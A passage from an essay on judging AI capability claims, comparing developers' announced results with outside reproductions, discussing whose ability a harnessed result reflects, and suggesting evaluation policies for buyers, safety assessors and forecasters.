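| OpenAI: six First Proof solutions are probably correct | OpenAI withdrew one |
| An essayist: o3-mini is about as good as Hungary's best 14-year-old | he later wrote that longer reasoning had helped the model more than he expected |
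| Semgrep: Opus 4.6 misses the OpenBSD flaw in all eight whole-file attempts | with Vidoc's harness, it found the flaw in three attempts out of three |
| MerLean, a harness built mainly on GPT-6 Astra: four of ten First Proof problems | Astra solved seven with one prompt per problem |

In these cases, OpenAI's claims were fairly reliable about whether a result was real, but less reliable about whether customers could soon get the same performance. The outsiders' scores were presumably accurate for the configurations they tested, but anyone who concluded from them that the model couldn't do the task would have been wrong about the OpenBSD flaw and three of the First Proof problems. These are only a few cases, and correct findings that a model couldn't do something may have attracted less attention. A later model's success also doesn't show that a verdict on an earlier model was wrong.

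Counting how many people agree can mislead. If *X* and *Y* both assert *H*, their combined evidence changes the odds by a factor of

$$\frac{P(X\mid H)}{P(X\mid \neg H)}\times\frac{P(Y\mid X,H)}{P(Y\mid X,\neg H)},$$

where *X* and *Y* stand for the two people's assertions. If *Y* would repeat *X* whether or not *H* is true, the second fraction equals one and *Y* adds nothing. Twenty news reports of o3's 25% on FrontierMath, all based on OpenAI's announcement, are therefore worth no more than the announcement. Similarly, five outside failures in the same bare harness may amount to little more than one. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, disputes that Goldman's principle holds in general, but it is hard to fault in cases like these, where everyone relied on the same announcement or harness.

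### Whose ability is it?

Even people who trust a score can disagree about whether to attribute the result to the model if it took a special harness, a huge budget and a team of engineers.

Harding and Sharadin hold that a model has an ability no matter how expensive the conditions in which it succeeds. They also hold that a model behind a content filter lacks the ability as deployed but keeps the general ability, much as a vase in thick bubble wrap is still breakable.

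They do set limits. They suggest treating whatever testers hold fixed in every evaluation as part of the model, and they say very complex scaffolding can amount to a new model. But if a little fine-tuning produces an ability, they take that as indirect evidence that the original model already had it. They suggest measuring how hard an ability is to elicit by how much computation the fine-tuning needs. By this measure, an ability that appears after one example belongs to the original model much more clearly than one that takes months of training.

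Large inference budgets are harder to classify. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sorts tasks into effectively impossible, reliably solvable and in between, based on a model's chance of solving them within a given budget. A larger budget can move a task from one group to another. If a model usually needs 1,024 attempts to solve a problem, and a program can recognise a correct answer, it makes sense to say that the model can solve the problem in 1,024 attempts, but the claim is easy to misread if the number of attempts is left out.

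Replacing one part at a time can help decide who deserves the credit. If an ability remains in a plain harness with no human help, it is reasonable to credit the model. GPT-6 Astra's seven First Proof solutions in October pass this test. Credit for the two further problems that ProofCouncil solved goes to the system, meaning the model and harness together. OpenAI's five proofs in February came from several checkpoints, and staff suggested which strategies to retry, so on the published evidence the credit goes to the team. If the staff's suggestions made no difference, much of that credit would move to the model.

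Harding and Sharadin also separate what a model can do from what a person can do with it. An inexperienced programmer may be able to write malware with a model's help even if the model can't do so alone. For a safety assessment, what the two can do together can matter more than how much each contributes.

### Matching the policy to the purpose

The fairest way to compare models is probably to use each developer's settings, provided that any customer can buy them and every model gets the same spending limit. Chollet's later position on ARC-AGI-3 is close to this. It is also useful to report a result under one minimal condition, because the difference between the two results shows how much a model depends on its developer's tools. Researchers who want to know why one training method beats another need more control, so they have good reason to follow Rogers and use open models.

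For someone buying a model, the developer's deployed settings matter most, and the buyer can test them on its own work. An accounting firm, for example, should run a few hundred of its past tax returns through the product and record the errors, refusals and cost. An unreleased model's score shouldn't affect what the firm pays today, though it might be a reason to avoid a three-year contract.

For assessing danger, discounting an unreproduced result is much safer than waiting for someone to reproduce it. Suppose a precaution costs $1 million and would prevent a loss of $20 million if the model has a dangerous ability. The precaution is worth taking if the probability that the model has the ability is above 5%. In the earlier example, that probability was still 71% after the outsider's failed test, and 23% even after the much better test. A regulator who accepted only reproducible results would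 take no precaution in either case. However, discounting could lead to unnecessary precautions if a developer exaggerates its model's dangers, perhaps to advertise it or to justify restricting access.

For forecasting, developers' claims are most useful as early signs of what customers will be able to buy. A forecaster who waited for public models to match o3-preview's scores would have been about a year late, but one who assumed that the o3 that went on sale would match them would have expected too much of it. Forecasters can do better by recording each claim with its date and configuration, predicting when a public model will match it, and using the results to adjust how much they discount each developer's claims.
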